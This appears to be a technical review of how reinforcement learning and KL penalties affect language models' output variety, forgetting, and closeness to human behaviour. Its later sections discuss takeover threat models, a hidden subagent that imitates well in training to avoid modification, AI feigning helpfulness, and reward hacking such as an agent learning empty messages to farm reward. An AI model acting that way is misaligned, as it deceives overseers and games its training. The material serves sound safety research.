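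In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossover in real models working on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RLVR models did better with few attempts, but the pre-trained models they came from caught up and often overtook them with many. The RLVR models' solutions tended to be fairly probable under the pre-trained models. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, mostly made models more reliable at finding kinds of solution the pre-trained models could already produce, and narrowed the range of problems the trained models could solve.

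A large k also gives a model more chances to guess the right answer. Answers in AIME, a US mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the models' reasoning and found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they checked. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

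In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason why a model's outputs can keep losing variety after the loss has stopped helping. They study small transformers that find paths through graphs and receive a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Without a KL penalty, the basic policy-gradient method has the same training loss as supervised fine-tuning on the valid paths the model generates. The researchers find that the model's paths keep becoming less varied even after all its paths on the training problems are valid.

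Chance alone can produce this loss of variety. Suppose a model divides its answers evenly between two valid paths, and each round of training refits it completely to ten of its own samples. One path will usually appear more often than the other, and the model will favour it in the next round. On average, the chance that two samples differ falls by a tenth each round, from 50% at the start to about 6% after 20 rounds. Real training takes smaller steps, so the drift would be slower, but the reward would not correct it. Wang and colleagues find that a KL penalty helps to preserve variety but lowers accuracy somewhat.

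The main reply to Yue and colleagues came from ProRL, an Nvidia project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. On many of these tasks, the original model found no correct solution however many samples the researchers drew, while the trained model succeeded every time. The ProRL team concluded that RLVR can find new solutions when training is long enough and the tasks are unfamiliar enough to the original model.

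Zero successes only put an upper limit on the original model's success rate. If the model fails 256 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1.2%, but it could still be 0.5%. Even so, raising a success rate from below 1% to 100% is a large practical gain. The two sets of results are compatible, because training can make the model reliable on some problems it almost never solved before and worse on others it used to solve occasionally. Average pass@k over a benchmark combines these gains and losses, so it cannot show how many problems improved and how many got worse.

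### Changes to a few tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR versions of it. It measured how much the trained models' next-token distributions differed from the original model's at each position in their answers to AIME problems. More than 98% of positions had almost no difference with the SimpleRL training recipe, and more than 83% with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger changes. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

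The few changes accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Meng and colleagues generated answers with the original model but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two distributions differed substantially. With SimpleRL, replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer, or less than 4%, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. With DAPO, replacing about 280 tokens, or 8%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%. Putting a similar share of the original model's tokens into the trained models' answers brought accuracy back to about 8%, even though most of these tokens looked reasonable.

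Most of the tokens that the trained models came to favour were already likely before training. Where the distributions differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three in over 80% of cases with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had an original probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. At the token level, this supports Yue and colleagues' view that RLVR mostly selects from what the model could already do.

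A series of likely choices can still make an unlikely answer. If the original model gives each of 38 important tokens a probability of 80%, it makes all 38 choices about once in 4,800 attempts. At 50% each, it does so about once in 275 billion. The original model may also solve the problem in other ways, so its success rate should be higher than these figures. But it can have almost no chance of producing a particular solution even when every token in it is plausible, which would reconcile the sparse changes with ProRL's results.

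The same arithmetic applies to the variety that training removes. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has ten points where the original model is equally likely to take either of two approaches. If training makes the model always take the same approach at each of these points, only one of the 1,024 possible combinations remains, even though 99% of the positions are unchanged.

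## Whether changing the divergence restores coverage

If the direction of the KL causes the loss of coverage, a different divergence should reduce that loss. Researchers have tried two kinds of change. The first alters the penalty that ties the model to M0, for example from D_KL(M||M0) to D_KL(M0||M). GX-Chen and colleagues showed that this also changes the target, because a different distribution then optimises the objective. The second keeps the target G but changes the divergence used to train towards it, for example from D_KL(M||G) to D_KL(G||M). A fully flexible model could reach G with either divergence, so any difference in the results must come from the limits of the model or the optimiser.

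The argument that reverse KL is mode seeking is about the divergence from the target. Most recent experiments change the penalty instead, so they test that argument only indirectly.

### Approaching the same target with a forward KL

To minimise D_KL(G||M) directly, a developer would need samples from G, which nobody has. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, used weighted samples from the model instead. The gradient of the forward KL can be written as an average over either distribution:

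−Σ G(x) ∇log M(x) = −Σ M(x) · ρ(x) · ∇log M(x), where ρ(x) = G(x)/M(x)

The samples on the right-hand side come from M, and each counts ρ times. If an answer has a probability of 30% under the target and 1% under the model, each appearance of that answer counts 30 times. Computing ρ requires the constant Z from the formula for G, and a similar weighted average over the model's samples estimates Z.

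Go and colleagues proved that the gradient of any f-divergence has this form, with a different function of ρ as the weight. The weight works like a reward, so a positive value in the table raises an answer's probability and a negative value lowers it. I have subtracted constants from the weights in the table, which does not affect the average gradient.

| ρ (target relative to model) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
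|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.0001 | −1 | −9.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

Forward KL strongly rewards an answer that the model gives too rarely and only mildly discourages nonsense, while reverse KL does the opposite. But even a reward of 29 has no effect until the model samples the answer, and most batches don't contain a rare answer. The forward KL gradient is therefore correct on average but very noisy.

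Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one task, the reward favoured positive sentiment, and β was 0.1. Training on the reverse KL produced the most positive and least varied text. It reached by far the lowest reverse KL but did not lower the other three divergences. Training on any of the others lowered all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

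In another task, the text had to contain a given word. The original model used "amazing" in about one text in 1,000 and "Wikileaks" in about eight in a million. Every other divergence brought the model closer to the target than forward KL did, even when the researchers measured closeness by forward KL. They suspect noise was the reason. If the target is the original model restricted to texts that contain "Wikileaks", each such text starts with a ρ of 125,000 and every other text has a ρ of zero. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still lagged behind. Training with forward KL may therefore be a poor way to get coverage, even though the objective is meant to encourage it.

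Across the tasks, reverse KL tended to give text that met the goal better but was less varied than text from forward KL. Jensen–Shannon offered a good compromise. In the sentiment task, the methods ranked in much the same order for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Go and colleagues also tested reverse KL without misspecification. Their target was itself a model with the same architecture, so the trained model could match it exactly. The entropy of the output fell sharply at first, but the model then recovered and covered the rest of the target. This fits the view that reverse KL drops modes permanently only when the model cannot represent them all, but it also shows that coverage can fall temporarily even when the model can represent them.

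### What the usual penalty computes

Experiments on the penalty raise a more basic problem, which is that the code often penalises something other than the reverse KL. GRPO implementations usually estimate the penalty from each token the model samples. With u = M0/M for that token, two common estimates are

k1 = −log u

k3 = u − 1 − log u

Both estimators equal the reverse KL at that point in the text when averaged over the model's samples. The extra u − 1 term in k3 averages to zero and usually makes the estimate less noisy.

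Training needs the gradient of this average, however, and M affects the average through both the value of the estimate for each token and how often each token appears. When a developer adds the estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the effect on the value. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) proves that the gradient of k1 then averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty, and that the gradient of k3 averages to that of the forward KL, D_KL(M0||M). The paper calls this divergence "reverse" because it uses the two labels the opposite way.

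In practice, k3 gives each sampled token a reward of u − 1, as in the forward KL column of the table above with M0 as the target. The whole effect of k3 comes from this u − 1 term, which was meant only to reduce noise. Doubling the term would double the strength of the penalty but leave the average of the estimate unchanged.

Even so, k3 does not give the forward KL over whole answers. By the chain rule, that divergence averages over partial answers sampled from M0, but the code uses partial answers sampled from the current model. If the current model has stopped using some approach to a problem, the penalty does not reflect how M0 would have continued it. Tang and Munos show that the token-level version does not match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole texts.

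According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), nearly every GRPO implementation adds k3 to the loss. Some models that researchers describe as trained with a reverse KL penalty may therefore have had a token-level forward penalty. If such a model loses variety, the direction of its penalty cannot explain why.

Subtracting k1 from the reward, instead of adding it to the loss, gives the correct reverse-KL gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares this with the usual method. With β = 0.05, the correct version raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 61.3% to 64.0%. On college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of training, accuracy was 19% higher in relative terms. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Placing k1 in the loss often made training unstable, and placing k3 in the reward made it collapse. These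 results do not measure variety, but they give no reason to prefer the accidental forward penalty.

### Evidence for a covering penalty

The main evidence for changing the penalty comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each prompt from the original model, M0. For Llama 3.1 8B, they counted a prompt as nearly solved if at least six of the eight answers were correct. On these prompts they gave the model no reward and trained it only to stay close to M0, using either a forward KL or a Jensen–Shannon divergence. They trained it on the remaining prompts using the reward with no penalty.

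The forward version is simple to run. The developer stores correct answers from M0 and trains the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss, alongside reinforcement learning on the harder prompts.

Li and colleagues trained Llama to write database queries for a benchmark called Bird. They then tested it on Bird, on Spider (which has different databases), and on six sets of mathematics problems. The mathematics column averages pass@k over the six sets, with k between 8 and 64.

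| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird itself, forward and reverse KL performed almost equally, and both left pass@16 below that of the original model. On other tasks, forward KL did better, scoring about five points higher than reverse KL on Spider and more than twelve points higher on mathematics, where it preserved all of the original model's performance.

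Li and colleagues also found that models trained with a reverse KL or no penalty still solved only about 85% of the problems that the original model had solved in eight attempts. Some of that loss is probably due to chance, because a model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has only a 57% chance of solving it again in another eight, even with no further training.

The comparison with reverse KL changes more than the divergence. The forward penalty applies only to prompts that the model could already solve, and those prompts no longer contribute to the reward. The model also trains on stored answers from M0, and earlier work on forgetting found that stored examples can preserve an old mode without changing the objective. A cleaner test would apply a reverse KL penalty to the same prompts.

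The α-divergences, a family that runs between the two directions of KL, allow a better-controlled comparison. In Li and colleagues' method, pass@16 on Spider was 80.1% at α = 0.2, 82.5% at 0.5 and 83.6% at 0.8. Increasing α moves the divergence towards the forward KL, which scored 85.7%. We would expect this pattern if the direction matters, but the same coefficient may also penalise the model more strongly under one divergence than another.

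Increasing coverage eventually lowers accuracy. When Li and colleagues used every prompt for both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon penalty, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, slightly above the original model's, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below that of GRPO with no penalty. When they applied the penalty only to the 8% of prompts that the model had solved in all eight attempts, it still reached 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider, so a small amount of rehearsal preserved much of what the model could do.

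Training on mathematics gave similar but smaller differences. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k rose from 65.4% to 68.0% with reverse KL and to 70.4% with forward KL. For Llama, the average fell from 55.1% to 49.6% with reverse KL and to 54.4% with forward KL.

### Matching rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes a method meant to approximate a forward KL to the target. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The method gives each answer a target share of the group proportional to exp(r/α), where α is now a temperature. It then adds the squared difference between the target share and the model's share to the GRPO loss.

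The researchers tested it on problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, where many answers are valid but few are nearly optimal. They scored each valid answer against a standard solver's answer. The average score rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% when the problems were given as text, and from 38.4% to 43.1% when they were given as images. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

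Wider exploration could explain the better answers, but the scores do not measure variety, and the trained model had lower entropy than with GRPO. The method may also fail to cover modes, for two reasons. First, the group contains only answers that the model has written, so an answer it never gives has no target share. Second, the method computes the model's shares from the average log probability per token. Suppose two answers of 200 tokens have equal rewards, but the model writes one of them 485 million times as often as the other. Their log probabilities differ by 20 nats, or 0.1 nats per token, so the method would treat the model's shares as 52.5% and 47.5% and barely penalise the imbalance.

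The choice of squared error seems to matter more than the idea of covering. Replacing squared error with a Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a score of 38.6%, almost the same as the 38.4% for GRPO.

### Where reverse KL did better

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found an advantage for reverse KL. Their method addresses another flaw in the usual penalty. When it is part of the loss, the penalty on each token covers only that token's own KL, even though an early token affects which tokens come later and therefore the KL of the rest of the answer. Their method penalizes each token for the log ratios between M and M0 from that point to the end of the answer.

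Yao and colleagues tested forward and reverse KL penalties on Qwen3-1.7B. With k3 estimates, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six mathematics benchmarks, including 84.8% against 75.6% on MATH500 and 32.2% against 22.3% on AIME 2024. Forward KL scored higher on AIME 2025, with 18.9% against 11.8%. They suggest that forward KL kept the model's entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

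The result depends on details of the implementation. When Yao and colleagues subtracted a baseline from the penalty, reverse KL still led on four benchmarks but now trailed on MATH500, 68.3% to 75.2%. They also estimated the forward penalty from the current model's answers, while Li and colleagues trained on answers from M0. Only answers from M0 can reintroduce an approach the model has stopped using, which may explain why the two studies disagree.

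With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 35.3% before training to 51.3% with the usual penalty, 53.1% with no penalty and 63.9% with the corrected reverse penalty. A reverse KL penalty can therefore accompany better results over many attempts. The benefit was less consistent at 4 billion parameters, where the usual penalty did better on both AIME tests.

### Penalising changes among correct answers only

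A penalty towards M0 also preserves its mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this precise by splitting the forward KL into three parts. If M0 is correct with probability a0 and M with probability a, then

D_KL(M0||M) = d(a0, a) + a0 · (KL among correct answers) + (1 − a0) · (KL among wrong answers)

Here d is the two-outcome divergence from the earlier bounds. The first part penalises any rise in accuracy, and the last preserves the proportions of the wrong answers. The paper proposes keeping only the KL among correct answers, a method it calls CoKL.

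The paper also derives the best possible model under each penalty when correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. Suppose M0 is Model 1 from the four-answer example, which produces nonsense 10% of the time, and β is 0.1. The best model then produces nonsense 0.9% of the time with a forward penalty, 0.0005% with a reverse penalty and never with CoKL. All three leave the relative proportions of A, B and C unchanged, so for a fully flexible model the direction of the penalty affects only how many mistakes remain.

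The paper also tests a small network that, like real models, shares parameters between answers. Each input had several correct actions, some much rarer than others. The researchers compared CoKL against five alternatives: no penalty, an entropy bonus, and forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. They calculated every average exactly, which rules out sampling noise. With the methods matched at about 96% accuracy, CoKL covered more of the correct actions than any of the others. None of the standard divergences preserved coverage as well without giving up some accuracy.

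The table shows how much mathematical ability three Qwen3 models kept when they were trained first on mathematics and then on general conversation. A score of 100 means the model kept all of it, and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained with no penalty.

| Penalty during the second stage | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68.4 | 26.4 | −340.1 |
| Forward KL | 70.9 | 72.9 | 45.3 |
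| Forward KL, correct answers only | 73.6 | 73.3 | 43.1 |
| CoKL | 72.4 | 75.1 | 45.8 |

Forward KL retained more than reverse KL at every size, though the difference was small for the smallest model. The score of −340 means that the 4B model lost more with the reverse penalty than with none. The score probably exaggerates the damage, because the scale divides by the loss without a penalty, and dividing by a small loss produces extreme scores. CoKL retained only slightly more mathematics than the full forward KL, but it did better on conversation at all three sizes.

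These scores measure average accuracy, so they show that a forward penalty can protect a skill, but not that the model still solves each problem in as many ways. The evidence on coverage comes from the small network, where forward KL was not the best choice.

### Why reinforcement learning can forget less than supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, even though it minimises a forward KL. This is the opposite of what we would expect if forward KL protected what a model already knows. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robotics model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For each task, they trained dozens of models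 with different settings so that they could compare the two methods at the same level of success on the new task.

Reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar results on the new tasks but did much worse on the older ones. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in performance on the older tasks.

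To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that they could train to completion. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, the network had to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. They measured forgetting on a separate task, recognising pictures of clothing.

D_KL(M0||M), measured on the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the reverse KL, 80% for total variation and at most 58% for measures of weight change. In the language models, it explained 71%. Models with the same KL from M0 forgot about the same amount, whichever method had trained them.

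The researchers then repeated supervised fine-tuning with new labels, choosing the set closest to M0 among all sets that were always correct. These labels keep M0's correct answers in their original proportions, so they follow what Dymetman calls the filtered model. A network fine-tuned on them forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. When they instead fine-tuned a network on answers from a model that had been through reinforcement learning, it forgot roughly as much as that model. The training data therefore mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

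Another experiment, on science questions, found that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to M0 because it trains on the model's own answers (on-policy training), not because it also learns from wrong ones. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that learned from both right and wrong answers, all taken from other sources, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

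This result is consistent with the other experiments because the two forward KLs cover different distributions. Supervised fine-tuning minimises D_KL(data||M), so it covers the new data. Forgetting depends on D_KL(M0||M), which measures how well the model still covers M0. Suppose M0 answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. All three answers are correct, but the new data always give C. Once supervised fine-tuning has trained the model to always answer C, D_KL(data||M) is zero, but D_KL(M0||M) is infinite because the model never answers A or B. Reinforcement learning gives all three answers the same reward, so no answer has an advantage and the model does not change.

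Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and the family of models is convex, an idealised form of policy-gradient training ends at the always-correct model with the lowest reverse KL from M0. This is the filtered model if the family includes it. Ordinary training may not get there, because it can drift towards common answers, as Sinha and colleagues describe.

Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget a good deal, even when they forget less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on database queries with no penalty lowered pass@k in mathematics by eight points. Tests of ordinary accuracy can miss this kind of loss.

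Li and colleagues' forward penalty and the fine-tuning that caused the least forgetting both train the model on M0's own correct answers. This protects the range of answers M0 already gives, but it cannot restore human answers that M0 has stopped giving.

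## Whether staying close to the pre-trained model keeps outputs human-like

The direction of the divergence also matters for safety. A small D_KL(M||H) would mean that a model rarely does what people would not do. Pre-training makes M0 an imitation of H, and the KL penalty in RLHF then keeps M near M0, but these two steps do not guarantee a small D_KL(M||H). Even if M0 is a very good imitation by the measure pre-training uses and M stays near M0, M can still do things that no person would do.

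### The case for imitation

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. As imitators become more capable, they should get better at avoiding such obvious differences from human behaviour, whereas a more capable reward maximiser gets better at whatever earns reward.

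One of the six objections Cohen and Hutter address is that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler description than "achieve this goal as a person would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore conclude that people act optimally, and seize control to ensure success. Cohen and Hutter reply that no person has ever acted optimally in this sense, so the training data would contradict that explanation.

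Another objection is that the network might contain a subagent with its own goals, which imitates well during training to avoid modification and acts on its goals later. They answer that, during training, the subagent would merely approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. A fixed rule could do that equally well, so training would tend to gradually remove the subagent. They concede that this argument is not conclusive.

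Their case depends on how well the model imitates people, which pre-training measures by the forward KL. A forward KL of 0.01 nats over a whole episode allows 1% of the model's episodes to contain something no person would do. In a pure imitator, most of these mistakes would probably be harmless, because nothing selects for harm. Reward training, however, makes the mistakes that score well more likely.

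Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose a related approach that treats a language model as a predictor of what someone collecting data from the world would find. For example, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for what the researcher has written a year later. Pure imitation may not exceed the abilities of the people in the training data, but a predictor could describe the work of a more able person who might plausibly exist.

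The main danger they see is that the model may predict text by an AI instead of a person. If the most likely author of a brilliant future paper is an AI with harmful aims, an accurate prediction reproduces what that AI would write. The same problem affects M0 if its corpus includes AI-written text, because a low forward KL then means that M0 is close to a mixture of human and AI writing.

Hubinger and colleagues also ask whether RLHF leaves the model a predictor or turns it into an agent with goals. Korbak and colleagues' result favours the first possibility when training includes a KL penalty, since G is M0 updated on evidence. Hubinger and colleagues consider that possibility plausible but uncertain. Even if the model remains a predictor, the reward does not determine what it predicts. A reward for helpfulness fits both text by a helpful AI and text by an AI pretending to be helpful.

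### Two bounds that do not combine

Suppose the pre-trained model writes like people 99% of the time and otherwise produces J, a kind of text that no human writes:

M0 = 0.99 H + 0.01 J

Reward training then produces a model that writes nothing but J, so M = J. The three divergences are

D_KL(H||M0) = −log 0.99 = 0.01 nats

D_KL(M||M0) = log 100 = 4.6 nats

D_KL(M||H) = infinite

M0 imitates people very well by the standard of pre-training, and 4.6 nats is a modest distance for a whole response, yet M never produces human text. RLHF could produce a model like M if J received slightly higher rewards than human text. For example, if every J output has a reward 0.1 higher than every human one, J makes up 7% of G at β = 0.05 and 99.6% at β = 0.01.

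The failure is easier to see if we split the divergence we care about into two parts:

D_KL(M||H) = D_KL(M||M0) + Σ M(x) log( M0(x)/H(x) )

The KL penalty limits the first part. The second part is large when M gives high probability to texts that M0 produces much more often than people do. Pre-training does little to limit this second part, because the forward KL averages over human text and so increases very little when M0 produces some texts too often.

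Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that D_KL(M||H) can be infinite however small D_KL(M||M0) and D_KL(H||M0) are. In the example, if reward training changes nothing, D_KL(M||M0) is zero and D_KL(H||M0) is 0.01, but the model still writes J in 1% of its outputs, so D_KL(M||H) is infinite.

A very rare fault can make a divergence infinite, so the share of M's outputs that fall in J is more informative. The earlier bound on rare events allows M to produce J up to 8% of the time if D_KL(M||M0) is 0.1 nats, and up to 36% if it is 1 nat. The two limits together therefore restrict non-human output when both are very small. They are usually not both that small for long responses, because small divergences per token add up.

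### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

In the example, J was an error in M0. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator would contain something like J, because a careful learner should not be certain how people would behave in a situation it has never seen.

They study a Bayesian imitator, which considers many hypotheses about how the people it imitates behave. Each hypothesis has a weight that depends on its initial plausibility and on how well it has predicted their behaviour so far, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. The hypotheses are computer programs, and every extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

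The proof pairs every hypothesis with a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, then predicts near-optimal pursuit of reward. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Data from before E cannot change this ratio, because both programs made the same predictions. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives at least 2^−Δ of its weight to the reward-seeking behaviour. An agent that switches to that behaviour has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues.

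If Δ is 100 bits, the divergence is at most 69 nats. Over a million actions, this averages at most 0.00007 nats per action, which would add very little to a per-token penalty.

The extra code has to specify the reward, the event E and the target reward, and search for a policy. Adding up rewards takes little code, and E can be simple as long as it is new. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still new, which lengthens the shortest description of a new event. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A developer could therefore hardly relax the KL limit, however much data the imitator was trained on.

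This result fits with Cohen and Hutter's confidence in pure imitation. An imitator that gives a catastrophic policy a weight of 2^−100 would practically never follow it by chance, whereas a reward-trained agent can find that policy and follow it every time.

The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy exists within the KL limit, but not that training will produce it. The result also implies a danger only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal. Solomonoff induction is impossible to run, and language models resemble it only loosely. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that an agent able to extrapolate rewards to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards extrapolate further, since people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria without knowing which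 steps towards them are normal.

Cohen and colleagues also considered limiting total variation distance instead of KL, and found it worse. With a limit of 0.1, an agent could move 10% of its probability to the highest-scoring action even if M0 never took that action. Keeping D_KL(M||M0) finite prevents this.

### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, a pre-trained model with public weights. The model wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent that started from the same model wrote the teacher's. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on a small sentiment model's rating of how positive the reply was. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. The researchers limited the agent's total KL from Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats per episode.

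With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. Each empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5, and shorter turns left room for more replies. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further empty turns, so continuing them added very little. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher sent empty messages only part of the time, but still used most of its budget on them.

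A KL budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always produce a behaviour that M0 produces once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was further from human conversation than from M0, although they could not measure this.

They then made the conversations longer without raising the KL budget, which lowered the KL per token. The agent was silent about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL instead of the KL per token. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

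This was a small experiment, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The teacher's silence was also odd rather than dangerous. But the runs show that once a simple pattern has started, continuing it can add little KL divergence, even if people would rarely produce it.

### A reference model that underestimates

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing M0 with a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator considers all the hypotheses that remain reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

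Suppose one hypothesis gives A a probability of 60%, B 40% and J 0%, while another gives A 50%, B 40% and J 10%. The cautious imitator gives A 50%, B 40% and J 0%, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted both hypotheses equally would give J 5%, and reward training could then increase that probability.

If the true description of human behaviour is among the plausible hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than humans have of taking it. The ratio M0(x)/H(x) is then at most 1, so the second term of the split above cannot be positive. D_KL(M||H) is therefore no larger than D_KL(M||M0), and a penalty that keeps D_KL(M||M0) small also keeps D_KL(M||H) small, which the usual pipeline does not guarantee.

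The cautious imitator would do badly by the standard of pre-training, because it gives no probability to any human action that even one plausible hypothesis rules out, and its forward KL can therefore be infinite. This use of the penalty needs a reference model that excludes those actions, but pre-training rewards a model for covering everything people might do.

Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models could replace the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that keeping an agent this close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people.

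### When reward errors have heavy tails

The reward may also contain errors that the KL penalty does not control. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's real usefulness and X is the error. They ask whether a small D_KL(M||M0) ensures that a high U comes with a high V. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

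Whether staying close to the pre-trained model keeps outputs human-like depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards of M0's outputs have a heavy tail, a model can have both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL from M0.

Suppose the probability that M0 produces an output with an error above t is 1/t³. A model can raise its average reward by at least 10 if 1% of its outputs have errors above 1,000, which requires a KL divergence from M0 of 0.15 nats. It can get the same gain with only 0.0003 nats if one output in 100,000 has an error above a million. If the probability instead fell exponentially, as e^(−t), raising the average reward by 10 would require at least 7.6 nats.

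If usefulness has a light tail, a model with a KL near zero must be about as useful as M0, so the average reward could be enormous while users saw almost no improvement. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL than to produce such a model, which could leave room for real gains. This failure cannot occur when the reward has an upper limit, as in RLVR with rewards of 0 and 1.

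But they also prove that if the errors have a light tail and are independent of usefulness, and there is no limit to how useful an output can be, usefulness grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong condition, though. For example, suppose usefulness follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2. Almost all of the highest-scoring answers then come from this group, so selecting for ever higher scores leads to answers only about one standard deviation better than average, even though much better ones exist.

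To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two public reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They also used the Starling model to score 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat had generated. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

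They also searched for the strings that Starling would score highest. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, a model could instead produce only outputs that score in about the top one in 600,000 of Llama's samples, which would raise the average reward much more. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

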